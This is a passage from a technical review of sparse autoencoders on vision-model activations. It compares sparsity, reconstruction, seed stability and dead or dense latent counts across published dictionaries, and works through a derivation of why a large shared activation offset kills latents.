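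$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \alpha_i \,\lVert x - \hat{x}_{k_i} \rVert_2^2, \qquad k_1 < k_2 < \dots < k_h$$

The values of $k$ run from 64 to 6,144, the full width. The strongest latents appear in every term, as the first latents do in the size-nested version, and weaker ones only refine the reconstruction. The weights $\alpha_i$ are either all equal ("uniform") or larger for small $k$ ("reverse"), which favours sparser codes. After training, the researchers drop the TopK step, so every latent with a positive score is active. L0 is therefore an outcome of training and is limited only by the width.

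The main result is 80% sparsity with less than 10% of the variance unexplained. Sparsity here means the share of latents that are zero, so about 1,230 of the 6,144 latents are active for an embedding of 768 numbers.

The detailed results, converted in the same way, show that Matryoshka training has an advantage over ReLU. With 0.2% of the variance unexplained, the ReLU dictionary uses about 2,750 active latents and the uniform Matryoshka dictionary about 1,550, a reduction of more than 40%. The reverse-weighted Matryoshka dictionary uses about 1,050 but leaves 0.7% unexplained. All these counts exceed the dimension of the embedding, so the low error is weak evidence that the learned directions are meaningful.

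The sparsity percentage can also rise in a wider dictionary even when more latents are active. When Zaigrajew and colleagues doubled the dictionary to 12,288 latents, the sparsity of the reverse-weighted version rose from 82.9% to 88.4%, which they count as an improvement. But the number of active latents also rose, from about 1,050 to about 1,430.

The comparison with TopK is less certain. A dictionary with $k = 64$ can have at most 64 active latents, so 99% of its latents should be zero, but the published figure is 95%, which means 307 are active. For $k = 256$, the published figure implies 614 active latents. The reported errors (17.2% and 1.1% of the variance) may therefore belong to larger codes than the values of $k$ indicate. In a separate test, Zaigrajew and colleagues trained the Matryoshka SAE with only two values of $k$, 128 and 256. This SAE was at least about as sparse as the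 TopK dictionary with $k = 128$ and reconstructed about as well as the one with $k = 256$. This is better evidence that nesting helps, because the codes have far fewer active latents than the embedding has dimensions.

Better reconstruction did not produce more latents that the researchers could name. They compared each latent's direction with CLIP's embeddings of common words and kept only strong, distinctive matches. TopK with $k = 64$ had 238 such latents, the reverse-weighted Matryoshka SAE had 140, and the two ReLU dictionaries with the lowest error had 29 and 8. Single words describe visual concepts only crudely, but the ranking is consistent with the suspicion that many latents in the densest codes serve only to reduce the error.

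### SAEs against older linear methods

*Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces* (Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of sparse autoencoder (ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK) with semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (Semi-NMF). Semi-NMF is an older method that also writes activations as sums of learned directions with non-negative codes, but it has no encoder and adjusts each activation's code directly. The comparison used 600,000 embeddings from the COCO dataset for each of four vision-language models: CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP2 and AIMv2.

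They varied the sparsity of each method and plotted R² against L0. In all four models, all four SAEs explained more variance than Semi-NMF at the same L0. BatchTopK did slightly better than the other SAEs, and TopK and BatchTopK needed less tuning. On DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found that at about 200 active latents, Semi-NMF explained 67% of the variance and Convex-NMF, which builds its directions from the data points, explained 55%.

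In principle, a method that can choose any code should do at least as well as one that must compute it with a simple encoder. Semi-NMF's poor results therefore reflect the difficulty of optimising it on large datasets. They also show that L0 can be high at a given fidelity because the method failed to find a good sparse code, even though one exists.

### Picking latents one at a time

An SAE's encoder scores every latent in a single pass, so latents with overlapping directions can add the same content twice. Matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing, avoids this by choosing latents in sequence. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built it into an SAE called MP-SAE. It starts with the residual $r_0 = x - b_{\text{dec}}$ and repeats three steps:

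1. Compute the dot product of the current residual with every latent's direction.
2. Select the latent $j$ with the largest dot product and add that amount to its value in the code.
3. Subtract the latent's contribution, $r_{t+1} = r_t - (d_j \cdot r_t)\,d_j$, and continue with what remains.

In the earlier worked example, the six latents score 6, 3, 4, 2, 5 and 0.8. TopK with $k = 3$ selects latents 1, 5 and 3. Latent 3 points along the third axis, which latent 5 already covers, so the reconstruction overshoots there by 4. Explained variance falls to 0.69, from 0.94 with latents 1 and 5 alone. Matching pursuit also selects latents 1 and 5 first, but it then rescores the latents against the residual, $(0, 0, 0, 2)$. Latent 3 now scores 0 and latent 4 scores 2, and adding latent 4 makes the reconstruction exact. Real TopK encoders can learn to avoid some of these mistakes, since their weights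 need not equal the decoder directions, but they still select all their latents in one pass.

Because the directions have length one, each step changes the squared error by a known amount:

$$\lVert r_{t+1} \rVert^2 = \lVert r_t \rVert^2 - (d_j \cdot r_t)^2$$

The error cannot rise as latents are added, so a researcher can keep adding them after training until the reconstruction is good enough. A TopK dictionary, by contrast, tends to get worse when $k$ differs from its training value.

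Costa and colleagues trained MP-SAE on all image tokens from ImageNet, using the last layer of SigLIP, DINOv2, CLIP and a standard ViT and 25 times as many latents as dimensions. MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at comparable sparsity in all four models. Part of the density measured with ordinary SAEs therefore comes from the limits of a one-pass encoder. Reaching the lower L0 takes more computation, since a direct implementation compares the residual with the whole dictionary once for every latent it selects.

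The directions MP-SAE learned overlapped more across the whole dictionary than those of standard SAEs, but the ones active together overlapped less. Costa and colleagues interpret this as a better fit to hierarchical concepts, such as an animal and its breeds. They tested this on artificial data with 20 known features, some of them "children" of others. ReLU and BatchTopK dictionaries merged child features with their parents. The Matryoshka SAE that nests dictionary sizes kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings. MP-SAE recovered both kinds of structure unless sibling features overlapped heavily. Its algorithm is greedy, so an early bad choice can lead to a worse code than the best available. Costa and colleagues don't present MP-SAE as a generally superior SAE.

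### Extra penalties for TopK

TopK was designed to do without a sparsity penalty. Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini (2026), in *Beyond the Hard Budget*, found that adding one can still help if it acts on the scores before the selection. They tried two penalties separately, each covering only the latents that TopK selects at least once in the training batch:

- An L1 penalty on positive scores that were not selected for a given image. This pushes a latent towards zero on images where it isn't among the $k$ strongest, without shrinking the latents in use.
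- The ratio of the L1 norm to the L2 norm of the scores. If $n$ latents are equally active, this ratio is $\sqrt{n}$ whatever their size, so lowering it concentrates the code on fewer latents.

Neither penalty changes $k$, so L0 stays the same. The dictionaries had 8,192 latents each and were trained on embeddings from CLIP ViT-L/14, SigLIP2 and a ViT trained on labelled images. The main gain was in the Monosemanticity Score, which measures how similar the images that activate a latent are to one another. For CLIP on ImageNet with $k = 64$, the first penalty raised the average score from 0.464 to 0.505 and left explained variance at 82.4%. Halving $k$ to 32 without a penalty raised the score by a similar amount, to 0.498, but lowered explained variance to 77.5%. For the labelled-image ViT with $k = 32$, the first penalty raised the score from 0.346 to 0.474, while the ratio penalty raised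 explained variance from 77.6% to 80.0%. The dictionaries trained on SigLIP2 improved much less.

For each penalty, Jacquier and colleagues chose the strength that gave the highest monosemanticity among settings that reconstructed validation data no worse than plain TopK. Equal reconstruction was therefore a condition of the search, but it also held on the test images. The choice of images affected reconstruction more than either penalty did. With $k = 64$, plain TopK explained 82.4% of the variance of CLIP embeddings on ImageNet but 75.8% on the more varied Open Images dataset.

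### Why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee stability

If latents correspond to something in the network, two training runs that differ only in their random seed should find roughly the same ones. But the reconstruction loss depends on the sum of the active directions, and many sets of directions can produce equally good sums, so minimizing the loss doesn't require the two runs to find the same latents.

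Suppose activations are spread evenly around a circle. One dictionary has four latents pointing at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, another has four at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°, and each uses only the latent nearest to the activation. By symmetry, both explain 82% of the variance with an L0 of 1, yet they have no direction in common. Rare latents are poorly determined for the additional reason that they affect the average loss so little that training hardly distinguishes between alternatives.

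The usual measure pairs each latent of one dictionary with one of the other so that the average cosine similarity is as high as possible:

$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)}$$

Here all directions have length one and $\pi$ is the pairing. In the circle example, stability is 0.71. Fel and colleagues measured a stability of 0.54 for their TopK dictionary on DINOv2 and 0.71 for their ReLU dictionary, which reconstructed less well. They suggest that a score near 0.5 means that roughly half the concepts return and half are new. The average can't establish this, because it would also be near 0.5 if every latent had a moderately similar partner.

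Their remedy, the archetypal SAE, builds each direction from real activations:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

$C$ contains 32,000 cluster centres computed from the activations. Each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that sum to one, so each row of $WC$ is a weighted average of the centres, and $\Lambda$ allows small deviations from that average. This version reached a stability of 0.93 and explained 89.3% of the variance, almost the same as TopK's 89.5%.

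### Whether stability came from the starting point

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, dispute the explanation for this result. The published method initialises the decoder directions in every run to the same cluster centres. The two dictionaries are therefore identical before training, and may agree afterwards only because training changed them little.

On DINOv2 patches from ImageNet's rabbit images, two TopK runs with random starting directions ended 0.433 apart, where distance is one minus the stability score. Two archetypal runs ended 0.243 apart. Two ordinary TopK runs that both started from the cluster centres ended only 0.068 apart, and they explained 57.0% of the variance, compared with 54.2% for the archetypal SAE. The shared start was enough to produce the stability, and the archetypal constraint reduced it.

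Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal runs different starting directions on a language model, Pythia-160m. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from each latent to its nearest counterpart was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK. They did not repeat this experiment on images. Their image test covers a single class and one set of training settings, but it's strong evidence against taking the 0.93 as a sign that independent runs converge. It doesn't affect the other benefits that Fel and colleagues report. For example, on collages of known objects, single latents of the relaxed archetypal SAE detected the objects in DINOv2 with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK.

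A large shared mean can inflate this stability measure, as it inflates the cosine similarity of reconstructions. The average cosine similarity between DINOv2 cluster centres was 0.298 before Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the mean and about zero afterwards.

### Which latents come back

Frequently used latents appear to be much more stable than rare ones. Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five BatchTopK dictionaries of 4,096 latents on the same SigLIP2 embeddings and found an average stability of 0.16. The 512 latents with the highest average activation accounted for about 99% of all activation and had a stability of 0.92. Many of the others represented clear but rare concepts, such as yaks or Valentine's Day hearts, so instability doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless. The formula they give for their SAE has no decoder bias, so the latents must also reproduce the mean embedding.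 This may have raised the stability of the most active ones.

Even two latents with matching directions can behave differently, because their encoders may activate them on different patches. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by removing a latent's contribution from an encoder and, separately, that of its partner from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two effects on the output was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first effect. These were ReLU dictionaries, five for each setting:

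| Encoder and layer | Width | L0 | Explained variance | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 89.5% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 90.4% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 95.5% | 70% |

No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the passes are not chance matches. The densest dictionaries had the fewest reproducible latents, but layer, encoder and width also vary between the rows, so density may not be the cause. At layer 6, 208 of the 512 pairs with similar directions in both encoder and decoder still failed.

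For language models, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that JumpReLU was more stable than TopK at some sparsity levels, with similar explained variance. A hierarchical version of TopK was also more stable, but reconstructed less well. Stability thus depends on the training method as well as the network, so a low stability score from one method doesn't show that the network lacks reproducible directions.

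### The measurements side by side

Rows with the same letter in the table below use the same activations and can be compared directly. Set A comes from Zaigrajew and colleagues, set B from Jacquier and colleagues (on ImageNet) and set C from Fel and colleagues. Sets A and B use the same CLIP embedding but differ in width and training images, so only large differences between them are meaningful. Set C can't be compared with Li's dictionaries, even though both include ReLU dictionaries for DINOv2, because Fel and colleagues report giving every dimension the same variance, while Li divided all dimensions by one number.

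| Set | Method | Model | Token type | Width | L0 | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ReLU, weaker penalty | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 6,144 | about 2,750 | 99.8% |
| A | ReLU, stronger penalty | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 6,144 | about 2,160 | 99.6% |
| A | Matryoshka, uniform | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 6,144 | about 1,550 | 99.8% |
| A | Matryoshka, reverse | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 6,144 | about 1,050 | 99.3% |
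| A | Matryoshka, reverse | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 12,288 | about 1,430 | 99.5% |
| A (L0 uncertain) | TopK, $k = 256$ | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 6,144 | 256 or 614 | 98.9% |
| A (L0 uncertain) | TopK, $k = 64$ | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 6,144 | 64 or 307 | 82.8% |
| B | TopK | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 8,192 | 128 | 87.3% |
| B | TopK | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 8,192 | 64 | 82.4% |
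| B | TopK with L1 on unselected latents | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 8,192 | 64 | 82.4% |
| B | TopK with ratio penalty | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 8,192 | 64 | 82.6% |
| B | TopK | CLIP ViT-L/14 | image embedding | 8,192 | 32 | 77.5% |
| C | JumpReLU | DINOv2 | patches | 2,000 | about 200 | 89.9% |
| C | TopK | DINOv2 | patches | 2,000 | about 200 | 89.5% |
| C | Relaxed archetypal TopK | DINOv2 | patches | 2,000 | about 200 | 89.3% |
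| C | ReLU | DINOv2 | patches | 2,000 | about 200 | 83.9% |
| C | Semi-NMF | DINOv2 | patches | 2,000 | about 200 | 67.4% |
| C | Convex-NMF | DINOv2 | patches | 2,000 | about 200 | 55.5% |

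## Counts of dead and dense latents

L0 doesn't show how a dictionary spreads its activity over its latents. Two of Prisma's TopK dictionaries for CLIP each use 64 latents per CLS token, but nearly all of the 49,152 latents are active on some image at layer 9, compared with only about one in twenty at layer 1.

### Live latents in the Prisma suite

Joseph and colleagues list the percentage of live latents in their SAEs for CLIP ViT-B/32, without a cut-off or a sample size. These are the figures for the residual stream, rounded to one decimal place:

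| Layer | All tokens, ReLU | Patches, ReLU | CLS, ReLU | CLS, TopK ($k = 64$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 4.3 | 46.8 |
| 1 | 100 | 45.4 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
| 2 | 100 | 97.9 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 15.8 | 6.8 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 29.5 | 28.8 |
| 7 | 100 | 100 | 51.7 | 65.8 |
| 8 | 100 | 92.4 | 82.1 | 93.8 |
| 9 | 100 | 85.4 | 93.7 | 98.9 |
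| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94.6 |
| 11 | 100 | 55.7 | 100 | 98.0 |

In the first four layers, more than 95% of the latents in the CLS-only ReLU dictionaries are dead, and at layer 2 only about 1,250 are alive. By layer 10, about ten are dead. This increase in live latents is consistent with the CLS token gradually gathering image information. The early-layer latents died even though training included ghost gradients, an extra loss term meant to revive unused latents.

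At layer 0, TopK keeps 47% of the latents alive and ReLU keeps 4%, although both dictionaries represent the same token. The share of live latents therefore depends on the training method as well as on how much information the token contains.

Joseph and colleagues report the opposite trend in patch tokens, which they say use fewer latents in late layers as information moves to the CLS token. The evidence for this is weak. The share of live latents falls at layers 8, 9 and 11, but it is lowest at layer 1, and layer 10, the one patch dictionary with a strong L1 penalty, has no dead latents. The all-token dictionaries, whose training data were 98% patches, also have no dead latents through the last layer.

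### How the rule and the sample change the count

Suppose a latent is active on a share $p$ of inputs. The chance that it stays silent through $N$ independent inputs is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

*Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* reports that one of its most interpretable latents, for a raised half of the diaphragm, was active on 159 of 500,000 samples. This latent would have a 73% chance of appearing dead in a sample of 1,000 and a 4% chance in a sample of 10,000. Patches from the same image resemble each other, so a million patches are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent inputs.

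In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on patch tokens from DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, separately for each of four image datasets. They count a latent as almost dead if it is active on fewer than one in ten million patches, so the count includes dead latents.

| Dataset | DINOv3: dead | DINOv3: almost dead | SigLIP 2: dead | SigLIP 2: almost dead |
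|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds | 0 | 0 | 105 | 105 |
| CUB (birds) | 1 | 1 | 78 | 78 |
| Cars | 2 | 2 | 85 | 85 |
| ImageNet | 55 | 166 | 231 | 600 |

The two counts differ only on ImageNet, probably because of sample size. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images, or 12.8 million patches, so a latent active on exactly one patch has a rate of $7.8 \times 10^{-8}$, which is below the limit. The other validation sets have fewer than ten million patches, so a single activation puts a latent above the limit. On ImageNet, the number of dead latents for DINOv3 changes by a factor of three depending on whether latents with one activation are counted as dead.

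Gu and colleagues attribute ImageNet's higher counts to training on only 100 million patches, which cover less than a third of that dataset. The largest count, 600 latents, is under 4% of the dictionary.

Some definitions of a dead latent are much looser. *SPARC* (2025), which trained SAEs on DINOv2 and CLIP features, classes a latent as dead and resets it if its activation frequency stays below one in a thousand for more than 1,000 training steps. The public dictionaries for CLIP ViT-L/14 have 65,536 latents and 32 active per token, so their average latent is active on one token in 2,048 and would count as dead under this rule.

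For encoders of tissue slides, *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* (2026) counts a latent as dead after ten million inputs without an activation, a threshold taken from work on language models. Each input is the embedding of a separate piece of a slide rather than one of many patch tokens from the same image.

The number of dead latents in a dictionary can also change with the evaluation data. Zaigrajew and colleagues count a latent as dead if it is zero on every input. Their TopK dictionary with $k = 64$ has 335 dead latents out of 6,144 on its training set, but none on ImageNet. With $k = 256$, 296 latents are dead on the training set and none on ImageNet. New images could activate some of the dead latents, but it would be surprising if they activated all of them. The evaluation may have left out the TopK step and counted every latent with a positive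 score as active. That would also explain why the published sparsity figures imply more active latents than $k$ allows.

*MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher share of dead latents. They trained a ReLU SAE with 8,192 latents on chest X-ray embeddings from MedCLIP, whose image encoder is a convolutional network, not a vision transformer. About 30% of the latents are dead, yet the dictionary explains 98% of the variance with about 16 active latents per image. Renzulli and colleagues chose this dictionary because its latents corresponded most selectively to individual medical findings. They argue that inactive latents may reflect spare capacity rather than a failure of the method.

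A low dead count doesn't make a dictionary good. The 2024 CLS dictionary had no dead latents on 524,288 images, but a large cluster of its latents rarely fired. The share of dead latents also varies between networks, from under 5% to over 95% in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026).

### Average density

Because the firing rates sum to L0, the average firing rate is L0 divided by the number of latents.

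The sparsest dictionary in the table below comes from *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It allows each DINOv2 token an average of eight latents out of 32,000 and still explains more than 88% of the variance. The ReLU dictionaries for DINOv2 come from Li, and the transcoders come from *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026).

| Dictionary | Width | L0 | Average density |
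|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding, ReLU, weaker penalty | 6,144 | about 2,750 | 45% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 embedding, Matryoshka, reverse | 6,144 | about 1,050 | 17% |
| DINOv2 layer 6, ReLU | 6,144 | 552 | 9.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 layer 4, ReLU, all tokens | 49,152 | 2,068 | 4.2% |
| DINOv2 layer 11, ReLU | 3,072 | 76 | 2.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 transcoders, TopK | 49,152 | up to 1,024 | up to 2.1% |
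| DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 patches, BatchTopK | 16,384 | 32 | 0.20% |
| MedCLIP embedding, ReLU | 8,192 | about 16 | 0.20% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, TopK | 49,152 | 64 | 0.13% |
| DINOv2, archetypal BatchTopK | 32,000 | 8 | 0.025% |

Dead latents pull this average down. In Prisma's CLS-only ReLU dictionary at layer 2, an L0 of 712 is only 1.4% of the width, but only about 1,250 latents are live, so the average live latent is active on 57% of images. At least 650 of them must be active on more than a tenth of images for L0 to reach 712. The TopK dictionary for the same token also explains 96% of the variance, but its average live latent is active on only 2.4% of images. Most of this density therefore comes from ReLU training with a negligible penalty.

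Density also depends on whether one counts tokens or images. In the CLIP transcoders, about 5% of latents, or roughly 2,460 per layer, are active on at least one token of a given image. If each of the 50 tokens has the maximum of 1,024 active latents, the tokens share many of them, and each of the 2,460 is active on about 21 tokens on average.

Thresholds for calling a latent dense vary as much as those for calling one dead. At a 1% threshold, Gu and colleagues count 363 to 544 dense latents per dictionary. With 32 active latents per token, at most 320 could reach the 10% threshold common in work on language models.

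### The Kandinsky dictionary

The densest SAE in this literature is for the image encoder of Kandinsky, a model that generates pictures. Joseph and colleagues counted 122,631 active latents per CLS token. The original dictionary has 163,840 latents for an embedding of 1,280 numbers, so about 75% of the latents were active.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the developer's results. Only about 58,000 latents were ever active on the 1.4 million ImageNet embeddings used in training, and about 105,000 were dead, so no image in that set can have activated 122,631. A second version, trained on more varied images, has only 81,920 latents, of which 26% are dead and about 60 are active per image. A dictionary encoder with random weights and no bias would activate about half its latents, so a rate of 75% suggests that the embeddings differed from those the dictionary was trained on. They could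 have been scaled differently or taken from another stage of the image encoder.

Joseph and colleagues bring their count of 122,631 active latents closer to counts for language models by converting it to 479 per patch and then to about 120 on the scale of a text. They appear to have divided by the encoder's 256 patches and by GPT-2's 1,024 tokens. But all 122,631 latents were active on one vector, and dividing by the number of patches doesn't make the code for that vector sparser.

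### Dense latents in language models

A latent that is active on a large share of tokens could be a by-product of training, or it could represent something the network needs almost everywhere. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this on the language model Gemma 2 2B. They took the latents active on more than 10% of tokens in a late layer, removed the subspace spanned by their directions from every activation, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had far fewer dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared again. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

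Dense latents also tended to come in opposite pairs. For encoder vectors $e_i$ and decoder vectors $d_i$, Sun and colleagues computed

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

A score close to 1 means that another latent points the opposite way in both the encoder and the decoder. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. Latent values can't be negative, so a quantity that varies in both directions needs two latents, and one of them is active on almost every token.

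The retraining test shows that dense latents come from a particular part of the activations, but not that the network uses that part. Other experiments provide evidence that the network uses some of them. Certain latents track the distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, which helps to predict a full stop. Others affect how uncertain the model is about the next word, and removing their directions changed that uncertainty much more than removing random directions. Some latents in the same group had almost no effect, so the evidence for a function is stronger for some dense latents than for others.

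### Dense latents in image encoders

The closest match in images also concerns position. In their DINOv2 dictionary, Fel and colleagues found three latents that fire across the whole dataset, at relatively low strength. These latents indicate whether a token lies at the left, right or bottom of the image. Fel and colleagues also found pairs of nearly opposite directions, such as those for white and black shirts, though that analysis covered the whole dictionary, not only its dense latents.

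Another latent fires on the CLS token of every image and nowhere else. It seems to identify the token, since it is closely tied to the CLS token's position vector. With 261 tokens per image, its firing rate is only 0.4%, so a density threshold based on all tokens would miss it. Hundreds of other latents fire only on register tokens, which are extra learned tokens where the network can store information about the whole image. These latents respond to properties such as lighting and motion blur.

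Networks without registers often store such information in a few background patches with unusually long activation vectors. Varma, Rufail and colleagues (*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, 2026) trained separate SAEs on these high-norm patches and on register tokens, using layer 8 of the small DINOv2 models. Nearly all latents stayed alive, and both dictionaries were slightly denser than those trained on all tokens. When they replaced two or more of the four registers with their average values, the same five latents became the most active on every image. They interpret this as a general stabilising function. But the average values are the same for every image, so the replacement may have produced some of this uniformity.

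The multimodal radiology model reads X-rays, but its SAE was trained on a language model's activations. The developers found that a very small number of the SAE's latents were active on almost all samples. They saw no correlation between a latent's density and how well a written description predicted its activity.

No published study appears to have repeated the retraining test on an image encoder. Fel and colleagues removed positional information from DINOv2's activations and found that the tokens of an image still formed a smooth, low-dimensional set. This does not show whether a new dictionary trained on those activations would again have dense latents.

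## Controlled experiments on why latents die

The Prisma dictionaries differ in their tokens, activation rules and penalties, so their counts of dead latents can't show why latents die. To find out, Simon, Adams and Zou trained the same kind of dictionary on many networks in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that in the worst cases most latents were dead before training started, because the activations in some layers share a large constant offset. If that holds for image encoders, a high death rate doesn't mean images contain too few concepts to fill a dictionary.

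### One kind of dictionary, many networks

Simon and colleagues collected activations from five language models, nine models of proteins or genomes, and five vision models. The vision models were two sizes of DINOv2, two of DINOv3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. For fourteen of the nineteen models, they trained TopK dictionaries with 8,192 latents and $k = 64$ on a single layer, usually in the middle of the network. They tried a range of learning rates and kept the run with the lowest reconstruction error.

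A latent counted as dead if it activated on none of 100,000 held-out tokens. Gao and colleagues use a sample 100 times larger, but the average latent here is active on one token in 128, so few working latents should be inactive on all 100,000.

Dictionaries with no dead latents could be trained for every language model tested, but for many of the vision and protein models, even the best setting left most latents dead. AuxK, an auxiliary loss designed to revive dead latents, helped with some networks, but in the worst cases at least 75% of latents remained dead.

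Death rates also varied within networks, so the type of data can't be the whole explanation. In the protein model ESM3, more than 80% of latents died in early layers and fewer than 20% in later ones, with the same settings. The layers with many deaths had a few dimensions whose values were large and almost the same on every token. These outlier dimensions differ from high-norm patches, which are individual tokens.

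### How a shared offset kills latents

Before training, the biases are zero and each latent's encoder vector $w_i$ is a random direction of length one. The latent's score for an activation $x$ splits into two parts:

$$z_i = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean activation. The shift is the same for every token, and only the signal depends on the image or text. Suppose one dimension is always about 1,000 while the others vary around zero by about 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on the large dimension gets a shift of +10, so it is active on nearly every token. With a weight of −0.01, the shift is −10 and the latent never activates. Only latents with a weight close to zero on that dimension can respond to what the token contains.

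Outlier severity measures how large the offset is compared with the variation around it:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

The vector $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. At $\gamma = 3$, the mean accounts for 90% of the average squared length of an activation.

To predict how many latents die, Simon and colleagues use the fact that the dot product of a random direction with a fixed vector is approximately normal in high dimensions. The shifts therefore have a standard deviation of $\lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ across latents. A typical latent's signal has a standard deviation of $\lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ across tokens.

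Consider a latent with a shift of $-t$. It survives the ReLU if its signal exceeds $t$ on at least one of $N$ tokens. The expected number of such tokens is

$$N \left[ 1 - \Phi\!\left( \frac{t \sqrt{d}}{\lVert \sigma \rVert} \right) \right]$$

where $\Phi(a)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $a$. They treat the latent as dead when this number falls below one, which happens when $t$ exceeds $C \lVert \sigma \rVert / \sqrt{d}$, with $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$. For 100,000 tokens, $C$ is 4.26. The share of latents whose shift lies below this limit is

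$$P(\text{dead by ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left( -\frac{C}{\gamma} \right)$$

The dimension $d$ cancels, so the same formula applies to networks of different widths.

With TopK, a positive score isn't enough, because the latent must also be among the $k$ highest of $n$ on some token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ between latents much more than the signals vary, so TopK selects almost the same latents every time. The score needed for selection is then roughly constant, at $t_k \lVert \mu \rVert / \sqrt{d}$ with $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$. Repeating the argument with this threshold in place of zero gives

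$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\!\left( t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma} \right)$$

For $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 3$, $C/\gamma$ is 1.42, so the predictions are $\Phi(-1.42)$, or 8%, for ReLU and $\Phi(1.00)$, or 84%, for TopK. The TopK figures include latents that are already dead under ReLU.

| $\gamma$ | Share of squared length due to the mean | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
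|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90% | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 98.5% | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 39% | 98% |
| no upper limit | 100% | 50% | 99.2% |

With ReLU, the share of dead latents levels off at one half, because a random direction is equally likely to point towards the mean or away from it. With TopK, the share approaches $1 - k/n$, the point at which the same $k = 64$ latents are active on every token.

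A wider dictionary has more dead latents at the same $\gamma$. With 131,072 latents and $k = 32$, $t_k$ rises to 3.49, and the predicted share of dead latents at $\gamma = 3$ rises from 84% to 98%.

### How well the formula fits

On artificial data with one offset dimension, the share of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$. ReLU deaths followed the predicted curve closely, and TopK deaths did so above about $\gamma = 3$. Simon and colleagues got the same curves whether they changed the mean or the variation around it, which is good evidence that the share of dead latents depends on the ratio of the two.

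They then measured $\gamma$ and the initial death rate for 454 combinations of network and layer, 121 of them from the vision models. The rank correlation was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for TopK. A rank correlation shows only whether layers with a higher $\gamma$ tend to have more dead latents, but the ReLU percentages were also close in most layers.

The main exceptions were layers of protein models where the formula overestimated ReLU deaths by 5 to 15 points. The derivation assumes that the largest of 100,000 signals is about 4.3 standard deviations from zero. In one ESM3 layer it was typically 8, so some tokens activated latents that were predicted to be dead.

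For vision transformers, the measured value of $\gamma$ depends heavily on whether tokens are normalised first. Multiplying a token's activation by ten multiplies all its scores by ten and leaves their order unchanged, so at initialisation the length of a token doesn't affect which latents TopK selects. But a few very long tokens inflate $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look small. Simon and colleagues therefore normalise each token before computing $\gamma$, although they train the dictionaries on the original activations. In the largest DINOv3 model, this raised $\gamma$ by a median factor of 5.3, and by up to 16.9 in some layers. Without the normalisation, layers of that model with a higher $\gamma$ tended to have fewer dead latents (correlation −0.61).

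### Why training revives some latents and not others

A dead latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it can only become active again if other parts of the dictionary change. Simon and colleagues studied how this happens on artificial data, where they could set $\gamma$ and hold individual parameters fixed.

At $\gamma = 20$, latents that had positive scores but were never in the top $k$ revived within about 200,000 steps. Early in training, the latents that point towards the mean are active on every token, and their activations grow until together they reproduce the mean. Their activations then fall, as does the score needed for selection, so TopK begins to select other latents. Freezing the dictionary's bias barely changed this process.

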